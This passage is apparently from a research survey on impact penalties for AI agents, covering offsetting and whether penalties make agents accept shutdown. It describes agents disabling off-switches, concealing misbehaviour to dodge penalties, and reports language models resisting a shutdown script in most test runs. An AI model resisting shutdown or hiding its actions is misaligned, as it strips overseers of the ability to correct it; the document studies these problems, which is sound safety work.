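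Turner and colleagues also tested for offsetting, with a different reward and different agents. Their agent earned 1 point for pushing a vase out of the way before it hit a wall and disappeared, and the experimenters took 2 hidden points off its score if it then put the vase back. Most of these agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Agents put the vase back under AUP with the initial inaction baseline and under discounted relative reachability. They left it alone under AUP with either the starting-state or the stepwise baseline. The stepwise result was the same whether the penalty counted only losses or both losses and gains, and a version that learned without a model also left the vase alone. Two teams with separate implementations thus found offsetting under the same baseline, which is good evidence for the mechanism, though both tests used nearly the same small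 world. Each study also had a world with an off switch, where the choice between counting only losses and counting all changes mattered much more.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible effects needs the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability avoids offsetting because it does not penalize effects the agent could still reverse, however long the agent leaves them in place. A 2018 Future of Life Institute post on relative reachability had already raised a possible trade-off. People may care about some effects that leave every future option open, and a measure that accounted for them could reintroduce offsetting.

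## Which effects should an agent undo?

Designers want an agent that, like a person, closes doors it has opened and puts back tools it has borrowed, but doesn't put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Neither baseline produces this combination. With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door or return the tool. The initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to do both, but also a reason to put the vase back.

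### Restoring, compensating and cancelling in advance

The word "offsetting" covers several acts. An agent *restores* something when it returns what it changed to its earlier state, as when it closes the door it opened. It *compensates* when it leaves its effect in place and adds an opposite one. It *cancels in advance* when it arranges, before acting, for the effect to disappear later, like the agent that mounts a spring arm to push the rescued vase back onto the belt.

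The best-known example of compensation is an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as it has saved. *Worrying about the Vase* lists this behavior among the faults of measures based on how far the world has moved, and Arbital describes an agent that kills to keep the planet's death rate level. Whether the killing lowers the penalty depends on the deviation measure. Suppose the cure saves 1,000 people. If the measure tracks the number of deaths, 1,000 killings bring the difference back to zero. If it tracks each person separately, the killings change the fates of 1,000 more people, so the penalty doubles.

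Tracking individuals does not make the agent safe, though. The agent could kill the same 1,000 patients it cured and match the comparison world exactly, because they are dead there anyway. Restoration can therefore be as bad as compensation. People also often want compensation. For example, a customer is usually content with a refund for a mistaken payment, even though it doesn't erase the payment.

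Cancelling effects in advance can also be good or bad. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent paints a car with self-replicating nanomachines and gives each machine a self-destruct button, so people can abort the job halfway with little lasting impact. In another, the agent uses its first job to set up a hidden weather-control system, so its later jobs will disturb the weather less.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues decide whether an agent should undo an effect by looking at how the effect relates to the task. The agent should close the door after going through it, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store and nobody asked for the draught. It should leave the vase off the belt, since taking it off was the purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues similarly distinguish states that are instrumental to a task from states that follow from completing it. However,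 a penalty contains no information about which effects belong to which group.

### The open door and the red light

In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to go to the store and opens the front door to leave. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside, but closing the door behind it prevents this. Both routes take three steps. To compare the baselines, suppose the agent loses 10 points whenever the vase's condition, actual or predicted, differs from its condition in the comparison world, and loses none for any other difference, including the door itself.

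The initial inaction baseline compares the actual world with one where the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole. The agent loses nothing when it steps outside, because the vase is still standing. If it leaves the door open, the vase breaks at step 2, and the agent loses 10 points then and another 10 at step 3.

Under the stepwise baseline, the inaction rollout at step 1 predicts that the wind will break the vase, so the agent loses 10 points as soon as it opens the door. At step 2, the door is already open in the comparison world, so leaving it open is the same as doing nothing and adds no penalty. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent loses another 10 points for closing the door, because that saves a vase that was about to break.

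| Baseline and choice | Step 1: opens the door | Step 2: leaves it open or closes it | Step 3: reaches the store | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction, leaves it open | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Initial inaction, closes it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, leaves it open | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stepwise, closes it (losses and gains) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Stepwise, closes it (losses only) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

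If the penalty counts only losses, the stepwise agent is indifferent about closing the door, so it will leave the door open if closing it takes any effort.

In a driving example, a car stands at point A, and the agent earns 150 points for reaching point B along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. The road ahead has a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent loses 2 points for the time spent stopping, and the penalty for a difference in whether the pedestrian gets hit is 100 points.

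Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 100 points as soon as it accelerates, because in the rollout the car drives on through the light. When the agent reaches the light, the collision is already the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty and leaves it with 50 points. Braking would leave it with 48 points if only losses count, or −52 if gains count too, so the agent runs the light.

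No penalty weight makes the safe trip the best plan. If the designers double the penalty, the agent ends with −50 points if it runs the light and even fewer if it stops, so it stays at A. Under the initial inaction baseline, the comparison world has a parked car and an unhurt pedestrian, so the agent ends with 148 points if it stops and at most 50 if it runs the light.

Krakovna and colleagues use the door example to argue that the problem is general. Designers want a penalty to deter delayed harm, but some tasks require an action that will cause such harm unless the agent later prevents it. An agent driving to B, for example, has to accelerate. It can then prevent the harm only by offsetting, which means counteracting what it has already done. If a baseline never gives the agent a reason to offset, the agent has no reason to brake, but a baseline that does give one may also reward the agent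 for putting the vase back. The starting-state baseline avoids this problem in these examples, but it brings back the incentive to interfere, because the agent would also lose points when the pedestrian reaches the other side of the road.

They recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, accepting that the agent will offset, and using the task reward to protect the effects people want.

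### Building a reactor in the wrong order

Critics of attainable utility preservation made a related objection using the example of a nuclear reactor. Suppose an agent builds the dangerous parts first and the safety features second. After the first stage, the inaction rollout shows an unprotected reactor leaking radiation, so the agent incurs the full penalty for a leak. Adding the safety features does not cancel that penalty, and it incurs a second one if the measure also penalizes gains. If the agent builds the safety features first, no rollout ever shows a leak. The finished plant is the same in both cases, and the critics saw no reason for the penalty to depend on the order of construction.

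Defenders replied that the order does matter if somebody might switch the agent off halfway. They added that a penalty only has to leave one acceptable way of doing a job, and the agent can choose the safe order. But some jobs have no safe order. Every car trip, for example, includes moments when doing nothing would cause a crash. The defenders answered that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action, after which the trip would go safely even if the agent did nothing more. That moves the problem to the car, which people may find harder to interrupt than the agent that built it.

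The objection is hardest to answer when the agent learns about an effect only after causing it. Suppose the agent finishes the reactor and then discovers that a valve will fail. It could not have chosen a better order of steps, because it did not know about the valve. Under the stepwise baseline, the coming leak is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to replace the valve. The defenders' answer is that people should switch the agent off and make the repair themselves, which works if they notice the problem in time.

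This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a low-impact agent is for. The defenders want to limit what the agent does at each moment, given the current state of the world, so that it never has to judge which effects it should undo. The critics want to keep the world within the narrow range of conditions in which people do well, and an agent's own mistakes can push the world out of that range as easily as anything else can.

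### A reward for as long as the task stays done

The simplest fix is to change the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the agent 1 point in every state where the vase is intact, instead of rewarding it once for lifting the vase. As the conveyor-belt figures showed, this can remove the reason to put the vase back. The door needs no special treatment, because the agent gets no reward for having it open. Krakovna and colleagues admit that designers cannot list everything an agent should *not* do, but they think it is reasonable to expect the reward to cover what it *should* do.

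Suppose the agent in the cancer example earns a point per step for every living patient who is free of cancer. It now has a reason to keep its patients alive. But if the penalty tracks the total number of deaths, the agent can still lower the penalty by killing strangers, without losing any reward. To prevent this, the designers must also reward the lower death count, then the consequences of that lower count, and so on. Lindner and colleagues say that nobody can assign a reward to every consequence, except in the simplest tasks, and the penalty leads the agent to cancel exactly those consequences that have no reward.

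Lindner and colleagues also object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may make the agent tolerate other damage. In the vase example, the agent earns 2.8 points a step and loses 1.5, a net gain of 1.3. If the rescued vase drips on a carpet and the penalty for this is 1 point a step, the agent still does better by leaving the vase where it is. They add that many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its points gradually, and that an agent that earns points for as long as its work stays done has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem" and that it calls for a new baseline.

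### Restarting the baseline at each reward

A hybrid of the two inaction baselines comes closer. The comparison starts from the beginning of the episode, as in the initial inaction baseline, but restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the agent lifts the vase and collects its 50 points, the comparison restarts with the vase off the belt. If the agent put the vase back at step 5, it would lose 1.5 points for each of the 15 steps in which the vase lies broken, or 22.5 in all. Under the initial inaction baseline, it gained that amount by putting the vase back. On the way to the store, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so the comparison world still has a closed door and a whole vase. The agent therefore closes the door, and it stops at the red light for the same reason.

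This works only if rewards are rare and mark finished work. If the agent earns a point for every metre it drives, the baseline restarts at almost every step and turns into the stepwise baseline, so the agent runs the light again. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning, but a reward for getting through the front door would lead the agent to leave it open.

Restarting the baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the agent reaches the store before the wind blows, the restarted baseline includes the open door, so the agent never loses points for the vase. The designers therefore have to add an inaction rollout at every restart. But that rollout gives the agent a reason to cancel effects in advance, for example with the spring arm. The restarted baseline then includes the arm, so the agent loses nothing when the vase breaks.

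### The future-task reward

Krakovna and colleagues' bonus for future tasks runs its baseline from the start of the episode. Imagine one agent setting out from the current state and another from the baseline state, both towards the same goal, and say that they need n and n′ steps. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

β · D · (the average, over all future tasks, of γ raised to the larger of n and n′)

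D is 1 when the episode ends and 1 − γ before that, so with γ = 0.99 the final state counts a hundred times as much as any earlier one. If either agent can't reach the goal, that task adds nothing.

In the door example, suppose there are two possible future tasks, one of which involves the vase, and each takes ten steps from the store and fewer from the house. If the vase is whole, the average is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If it is broken, the task involving the vase is impossible and the average is about 0.45. The agent therefore gains about 0.45β by closing the door.

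The bonus is almost right for the rescued vase, but it still gives the agent a small incentive to break it. In the three-state world of the earlier example, only the goal of having a broken vase counts, because the comparison agent can reach no other. The bonus is 0.99²/3 while the vase is safe, two steps from that goal, and 1/3 once it is broken. The agent therefore gains about 0.007β by breaking the vase, which is nearly 7 points at β = 1,000, the highest value in the experiments. This is why Krakovna and colleagues still need a task reward that lasts as long as the vase is safe.

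The experiments are evidence about side effects in general but not about which effects an agent undoes, because they included neither an open door nor a rescued vase. The hardest worlds were puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls on the way. With two boxes, an agent without the bonus caused two side effects per round, an agent that calculated the bonus exactly caused none, and an agent that estimated it with a small neural network caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the agent with the neural network caused 1.04 side effects per round.

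The comparison becomes harder to calculate the longer the agent runs. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue, without experiments, that the future-task method accumulates errors because it has to simulate the world without the agent from the very start, whereas a stepwise method restarts its simulation from the previous step. Their argument applies to any baseline that runs from the beginning. Chance events also complicate the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should be compared with what this person was actually going to do, and it is unclear how anyone would find that out outside a simulation.

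### Cause and effect

Lindner and colleagues propose separating good offsetting from bad with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a task with a clear goal, the designers find the goal in the graph and follow the arrows leading out of it. The agent may not interfere with anything they reach this way, but it may undo everything else. If the goal is "the vase is off the belt", the agent must leave the vase intact, because the vase is intact as a result of being off the belt. An agent whose goal is "the agent is at the store" may close the open door, since being at the store didn't cause the door to be open.

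Arbital had already described the weakness of exempting whatever follows from the finished task. If the agent paints all cars pink, people will notice, and nobody wants the agent to prevent that. But if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, their spread also follows from the painted cars, so it would be exempt too. One could instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. This would exempt people noticing the colour but not the spread of nanomachines, which very few ways of painting a car would cause. According to Arbital, this may not be the right distinction either, since an agent that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radiation as possible, not the typical amount. Lindner and colleagues did not build their version, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a clear goal.

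They also suggest changing the rollout. The usual rollout assumes that the agent acts once and then stops, so an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. If the rollout followed the agent's actual plan, a driver who meant to brake would lose nothing by accelerating. When only losses count, stopping at the light would earn 148 points and running it would earn 50. But this holds only if the agent sticks to its plan. An agent that reconsiders at every step will run the light, because once it gets there, braking loses it 2 points and driving on incurs no new penalty.

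### What recent systems do

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not solved this problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* penalizes only negative effects, so its agent could close the door without penalty, but under its stepwise baseline the agent would gain nothing by doing so. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation. It allows other scoring functions in place of the auxiliary goals and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs, but neither change distinguishes effects the agent should undo from those it should keep.

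Engineers who build agents on language models have paid more attention to the difference between restoring and compensating. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action "compensable" if nothing can reverse it exactly but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. *Can You Undo It?* says exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, an agent with the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. It defines compensation as leaving a limited difference that the person in charge accepts. Both definitions rely on people to judge what is acceptable, which impact penalties were meant to avoid.

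Some of these systems also prepare their cancellations in advance. *SagaLLM*, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, writes a compensating action for each step when it draws up a workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of the agent's actions and uses it to undo the latest steps first when a task becomes unrecoverable. Because these systems don't undo a task that succeeded, they avoid the vase problem, but they would also leave the door open after the agent's successful shopping trip.

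### Undoing things too late

An effect that the agent should have undone at once may be better left alone later. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is desirable, as with the door, but warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people and other agents may have made decisions based on it.

An impact penalty with an initial inaction baseline can reward an agent for destroying what people built after its mistake. This baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never acted. Suppose an agent mistakenly dams a stream, and two years later farmers are growing crops in the dry bed. The comparison world has neither the dam nor the crops, so removing the dam and flooding the fields both lower the penalty. The stepwise baseline instead uses a comparison world in which the agent does nothing from now on. That world includes the dam and the crops, so the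 agent would incur a penalty for the flood.

*Can You Undo It?* tested a small version of this with text files. An agent edited a file, another writer sometimes changed it afterward, and the experimenters tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third method merged the versions, which preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added since. The deletion returned the database to its original state, so a penalty that measured only the distance from that state would have given it a perfect score.

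The cautious rule requires the agent to know what has come to depend on its action. If the action changed a file, the agent can check for later edits. For other actions, it would need a record of the decisions that followed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the vast majority of systems have no such record.

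## Does an impact penalty make an agent accept being shut down?

When nobody knows what now depends on an agent's mistake, switching the agent off may be safer than letting it undo the damage. Only some impact penalty designs can make the agent accept shutdown. The most reliable design compares each action with doing nothing, counts gains in ability as well as losses, and predicts far enough ahead to include the shutdown. Other designs can leave the agent's resistance unchanged or increase it.

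### Why agents resist

An agent has a *survival incentive* when its objective gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Almost any task creates this incentive. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering a coffee, which takes five steps, but a person will switch it off in two. Disabling the switch takes one extra step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the robot's expected return is 0 if it accepts shutdown and 0.9⁶, or about 0.53 points, if it disables the switch first.

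According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent with any fixed goal has a reason to avoid human override, but the incentive can reverse if the agent is unsure what its goal should be. Such an agent can treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be bad, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who model this as the *off-switch game*, point out that the agent may still prefer to disable the switch, learn more and then decide if it can get the same information elsewhere. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the result assumes the agent is already trying to serve the person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

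An impact penalty needs neither assumption. It is meant to work on an agent that has a fixed goal and the wrong one.

### Staying on as a gain in ability

The argument for attainable utility preservation is based on comparing the agent's action with doing nothing. If a person is about to switch the agent off and it does nothing, it will be off and unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. If it disables the switch, it can still achieve most of them. Disabling the switch therefore changes the agent's abilities a lot and carries a large penalty.

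In the earlier example with two vases and three auxiliary goals, the goals were worth 10, 10 and 8.1 from the starting state. An agent that is off scores 0 on all three, so avoiding an immediate shutdown changes their values by 28.1 / 3, or about 9.4 on average. Breaking both vases changed them by only 7.3.

The penalty also discourages the agent from shutting itself down when nobody intends to switch it off. Doing so would lower the same three values to zero and incur the same penalty of 9.4. The agent therefore has a reason neither to prevent a planned shutdown nor to cause an unplanned one.

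These figures assume that auxiliary goals score nothing once the agent is off. Two of the three goals are about whole vases, and a vase can stay whole without the agent. If the goals kept counting after shutdown, they would be worth 10, 10 and 0 to an agent that is off, and avoiding shutdown would change them by only 2.7 on average. Designers who want the penalty to strongly deter an agent from avoiding shutdown have to define the goals so that they stop counting at shutdown.

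### The 2018 theorem

The forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure* turned this argument into a theorem. Every goal in it, including the agent's own task, has a value between 0 and 1. The post measures penalties against a very small act, such as signalling a device to make one paperclip, and gives the agent a budget of N such acts. Suppose that disabling the switch is the best action for the task, and that the agent expects to gain u on its task if it stays on. It will then leave the switch alone whenever

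(penalty for disabling the switch) / (N × penalty for one paperclip) > u

Because u cannot exceed 1, a ratio above 1 is enough to make the agent accept shutdown whatever its task. If disabling the switch changes attainable utility by 0.5, making a paperclip changes it by 0.001 and N is 100, the ratio is 0.5 / (100 × 0.001) = 5, so the agent accepts shutdown. If N is 1,000, the ratio falls to 0.5, and the agent will disable the switch for any task that gains it more than 0.5. The post conjectures that a conservative budget will almost always meet the condition, but doesn't prove it.

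A companion lemma shows that if an agent would leave the switch alone without the penalty, it will also do so with the penalty, because doing nothing has a penalty of zero and no action has a negative penalty.

The theorem relies on the agent's own predictions, since the penalty compares what the agent expects after disabling the switch with what it expects after doing nothing. If the agent thinks shutdown has a 10% chance, both the gain from disabling the switch and the penalty are a tenth of what they would be if shutdown were certain, so a low estimate does not by itself make disabling the switch worthwhile. The post also considers an agent that thinks shutdown is unlikely and then sees a person bring out the switch. The stepwise baseline changes with events, so once the agent expects to be off if it does nothing, the full penalty applies.

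The proof applies to anything that is about to disable the agent, not only an off switch. The drawback is that an agent whose battery is running out would incur the same penalty for plugging itself in.

### A shutdown two steps away

The argument depends on the agent looking past its next action. Turner and colleagues show why with an example that has a single auxiliary goal, which gives 1 point for every step the agent is on. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch at step 1 or step 2.

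If it disables the switch at step 1, it can stay on forever, which is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With their setting of γ = 0.996, that is 250 points. One might expect doing nothing at step 1 to be worth almost nothing, since the agent is on its way to being shut down. But attainable utility measures the best the agent *could* still do, and it could still disable the switch at step 2. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch at once is

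1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

instead of 250. Counted strictly, the penalty should be even smaller. The agent is on throughout in both cases and earns the same points, so the difference is 0.

An inaction rollout fixes this by assuming that the agent does nothing after the action being evaluated. In one predicted future, the agent disables the switch at step 1 and then does nothing, so it stays on and can still attain 250 points. In the other, the agent does nothing at either step, so it is shut down and can attain 0. The penalty is now the full difference of 250. This requires the rollout to extend at least to the shutdown, and the agent's model of the world to be good enough to predict the shutdown.

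### What the grid-world agents did

Two teams tested this in a small world that the 2018 post called Survival Incentive and that Turner and colleagues later renamed Correction. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps, before it can get there, unless it disables an off-switch. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and not finish the task.

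| Baseline | Deviation measure | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses and gains | disables the switch unless λ > 1 | accepts shutdown |
| Starting state | Losses only | no result | accepts shutdown |
| Initial inaction | Unreachability | no result | accepts shutdown |
| Initial inaction | Losses and gains | accepts shutdown | accepts shutdown |
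| Initial inaction | Losses only | disables the switch | disables the switch |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Losses and gains | accepts shutdown | no result |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Losses only | disables the switch | no result |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | Losses and gains | disables the switch unless λ > 1 | no result |

Both teams found that measures that count only losses fail under the initial inaction baseline. The agent in the comparison world is off, so an agent that has disabled its switch has lost no ability by comparison and incurs no penalty. Unreachability passes because it depends on how easily the agent can return to the comparison world, and an agent without a working switch cannot return to being off.

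This conflicts with the earlier results on offsetting. Among the designs with the initial inaction baseline, only undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability passed all three earlier tests, including leaving the rescued vase alone, but here it disables the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that the pattern does not hold in another grid world, where an interrupted agent stays stuck in place while the episode continues. The result so far depends on how the designers represent being off, and real systems can be off in many ways.

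In the 2019 version, λ is the weight of the penalty, and a complete loss of attainable utility subtracts λ points. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it every auxiliary goal, so the agent nets 1 − λ for finishing its task, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. Without rollouts, disabling the switch adds almost no penalty, so the agent disables it. With rollouts, disabling it adds a penalty of roughly another 0.67, which leaves the agent worse off than if it had done nothing. By this rough count, an agent with λ below 0.5 would disable the switch even with rollouts. When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes any task that ends the episode, so its acceptance of shutdown is weak evidence that the penalty works.

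The penalty weight may also explain why the two teams disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best of eight weights for each design, and a high enough weight stops the agent in both experiments. Their own explanation is that disabling the switch is probably irreversible, and a comparison with the starting state penalizes irreversible changes.

### When the penalty favors staying on

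In the grid world, shutdown was coming whatever the agent did. Change that and some of the results reverse.

If the penalty compares the world with its present state, in which the agent is on, shutdown counts as a huge impact. In the vase example, being switched off lowers attainable utility by 9.4, while staying on changes nothing. Counting only losses does not help, because being switched off is a loss. The starting-state baseline has the same problem, since the agent was on when it started. This problem may not have shown up in the grid world because the episode ended at shutdown, so the agent incurred no penalties afterward.

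The initial inaction baseline causes a problem when the agent's own behavior is the reason for the shutdown. If an agent floods a room and somebody goes to switch it off, the penalty compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, where there is no flood and the agent is still on. Being off is a large departure from that world, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to resist. *Towards a New Impact Measure* raised this concern about relative reachability, because an agent that is off can't reach any of the states it could reach at the start. The stepwise baseline handles the case correctly, because the flood and the approaching person are already part of the comparison. The initial inaction baseline makes an agent close the door behind it, but it can also make the agent resist a shutdown that its mistakes caused, though neither team tested this.

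An impact penalty can also make an agent prefer being shut down. In the conveyor-belt example, under the initial inaction baseline, the agent ended with 23 points if it left the rescued vase alone and 45.5 if it put the vase back. If being shut down straight after the rescue stopped all further penalties, it would keep 48.5 of its 50 points, so it would do best to get itself shut down. If penalties continued after shutdown, the agent would lose this incentive, but it would again have a reason to resist any shutdown that counts as a departure from the baseline.

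Even stepwise AUP, with rollouts and gains counted, only makes an agent let *other people* switch it off. If people ask the agent to shut itself down, and doing nothing would leave it running, complying incurs the large penalty. Recent tests on language models show that this case arises in practice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they should shut down by continuing to run the command. None of these models had an impact penalty, but a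 stepwise penalty would have discouraged shutdown here, since it would have applied to running the command and not to waiting.

The penalty also applies to anything that changes the chance of shutdown. The 2018 post counts this as an advantage because, if people commit to switching the agent off when it misbehaves, misbehaving raises that chance and is penalized. But the agent can avoid this penalty by making sure nobody finds out. The post acknowledges that an agent would do small bad things only when it was practically certain it would go undetected, and it lists concealment among the ways to game the penalty.

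### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley, a philosopher, wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show which combinations of ordinary properties make such an agent impossible or difficult to build.

The *First Theorem* concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. Under six conditions, the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. Five of the conditions require orderly planning and choice. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead, and if it prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a higher chance of X. An agent that maximizes expected reward meets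 all five, even when a penalty is subtracted from the reward.

The remaining condition is that the agent doesn't care about the attempt itself. It must be indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to block the button. Whether a penalized agent meets this condition depends on its baseline.

- Under stepwise AUP, the attempt incurs a penalty when the agent makes it and leaving the button alone does not. The agent breaks the condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.
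- Under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, the penalty depends only on the state of the world and the time. The two histories have the same states and so the same penalty. The agent meets the condition, and the theorem applies in full.

This casts doubt on some of the passes in the grid world. If an initial inaction penalty makes an agent prefer being off, the theorem implies that the agent will press the button itself whenever doing so makes shutdown more likely. Pressing the button could not make shutdown more likely in the grid world, because shutdown was already certain.

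Thornley's *Second Theorem* shows that agents are rarely indifferent about the shutdown button. He imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the length of life is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can compare every pair, it can be indifferent between at most 6 of them. In the other 30 it prefers one of the two lives, so it will often have a reason to want the button pressed or not pressed. A penalized agent ranks all outcomes by a single number, so the result applies to it too.

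According to the *Third Theorem*, patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the shutdown button, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. Thornley shows that it will then give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2. If the agent simply adds up its facts, only a penalty worth more than 51 facts will stop it. A larger penalty deters more resistance, but some task reward will always be large enough to outweigh it unless the designers cap the reward. The 2018 theorem has such a cap, since no goal can be worth more than 1.

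Thornley considers training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but doubts that this would be enough. The dislike might cover only the methods that came up in training, and not promises, threats, decoy buttons or copies on other servers. It might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. AUP addresses the first worry better than the second. If the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly, AUP penalizes every method of staying on without needing a list, because each one raises what the agent can achieve. But whether the penalty is strong enough depends on its scale, which the designers have to set correctly.

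Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. He argues that a shutdown request gives an agent new information that carrying on may be dangerous, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent to defying it. He concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only with further assumptions about how little agents care. This is a fair limit on what the theorem proves, but impact penalties are meant for agents whose goals may be wrong, and their designers cannot count on those agents to respect people's wishes.

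Thornley's later work drops the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and gives it preferences only between lives of the same length. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in grid worlds, and the agents learned to choose at random between a short game and a longer one. Thorstad points out that these agents can miss any number of coins, because they will not reliably extend a game even when doing so is harmless and would earn more coins. A stepwise AUP agent would tend to keep the default length, which also misses coins but at least leaves the decision with whoever set the default.

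### Adding separate protections for the switch

Several proposals protect shutdown without measuring impact. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer that counteracts the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. In the paper's simulations, agents acquire an incentive to protect parts of that layer. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, so that it shuts itself down once it is capable enough to get around its restrictions. One danger is that it first builds other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. An impact penalty could complement this design, since creating a powerful successor greatly changes what is attainable.

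The most developed attempt to combine low impact with guaranteed shutdown is *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi. It begins with a proof that no single reward can meet all the usual criteria for accepting correction in every world where the agent can shut down, tamper with its reward or earn reward from catastrophes. The agent therefore has five separate scores, which Nayebi weights so that the higher ones dominate:

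1. deference, which is +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. low impact, measured by a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole world
5. the task itself, with a limited reward.

Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for preserving the switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 20 points on deference and can gain at most 19 elsewhere (12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task). It therefore always waits for approval, which a person can refuse. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy defers, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has no impact of the measured kind. If the agent learns its scores imperfectly, the chance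 of a violation grows in proportion to the error.

In this design, acceptance of shutdown comes mostly from the deference score. The AUP term ranks fourth and mainly discourages irreversible acts. The second score applies the AUP idea to one auxiliary goal, whether the switch works, so it measures what people can do to the agent. Because it uses an absolute difference from the agent's present beliefs, taken literally it penalizes repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one. However, in the original 2015 account of corrigibility, Soares and colleagues asked for agents that repair their safety measures.

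The guarantee becomes much weaker over several rounds. The proof requires every safety margin to be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task reward. This stops the agent from accepting a violation now for later rewards. But the margin for the impact score is smaller than that score's weight, which is less than a quarter of S because three larger weights rank above it. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, and γ below 1/9. The bound on violations also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 0.1, this factor multiplies the agent's errors by 111 over three rounds and by about a billion over ten.

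An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.1 values a reward three steps away at a thousandth of an immediate one. Designers can make an agent safer to switch off by making it this impatient, but the agent is then of little use. Thornley's Third Theorem describes the same trade-off.

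## After a costly mistake, should the agent repair the damage or be shut down?

Suppose an agent's impact penalty fails to stop it from flooding a storeroom by mistake. Some designs then reward the agent for draining the room, while others reward it for standing still so that people can switch it off and clean up. Standing still is safer if the flood came from a fault in the agent's understanding of the world, because the same fault could spoil the repair. Draining the room is better if the agent's understanding is sound and people would take a long time to notice the water.

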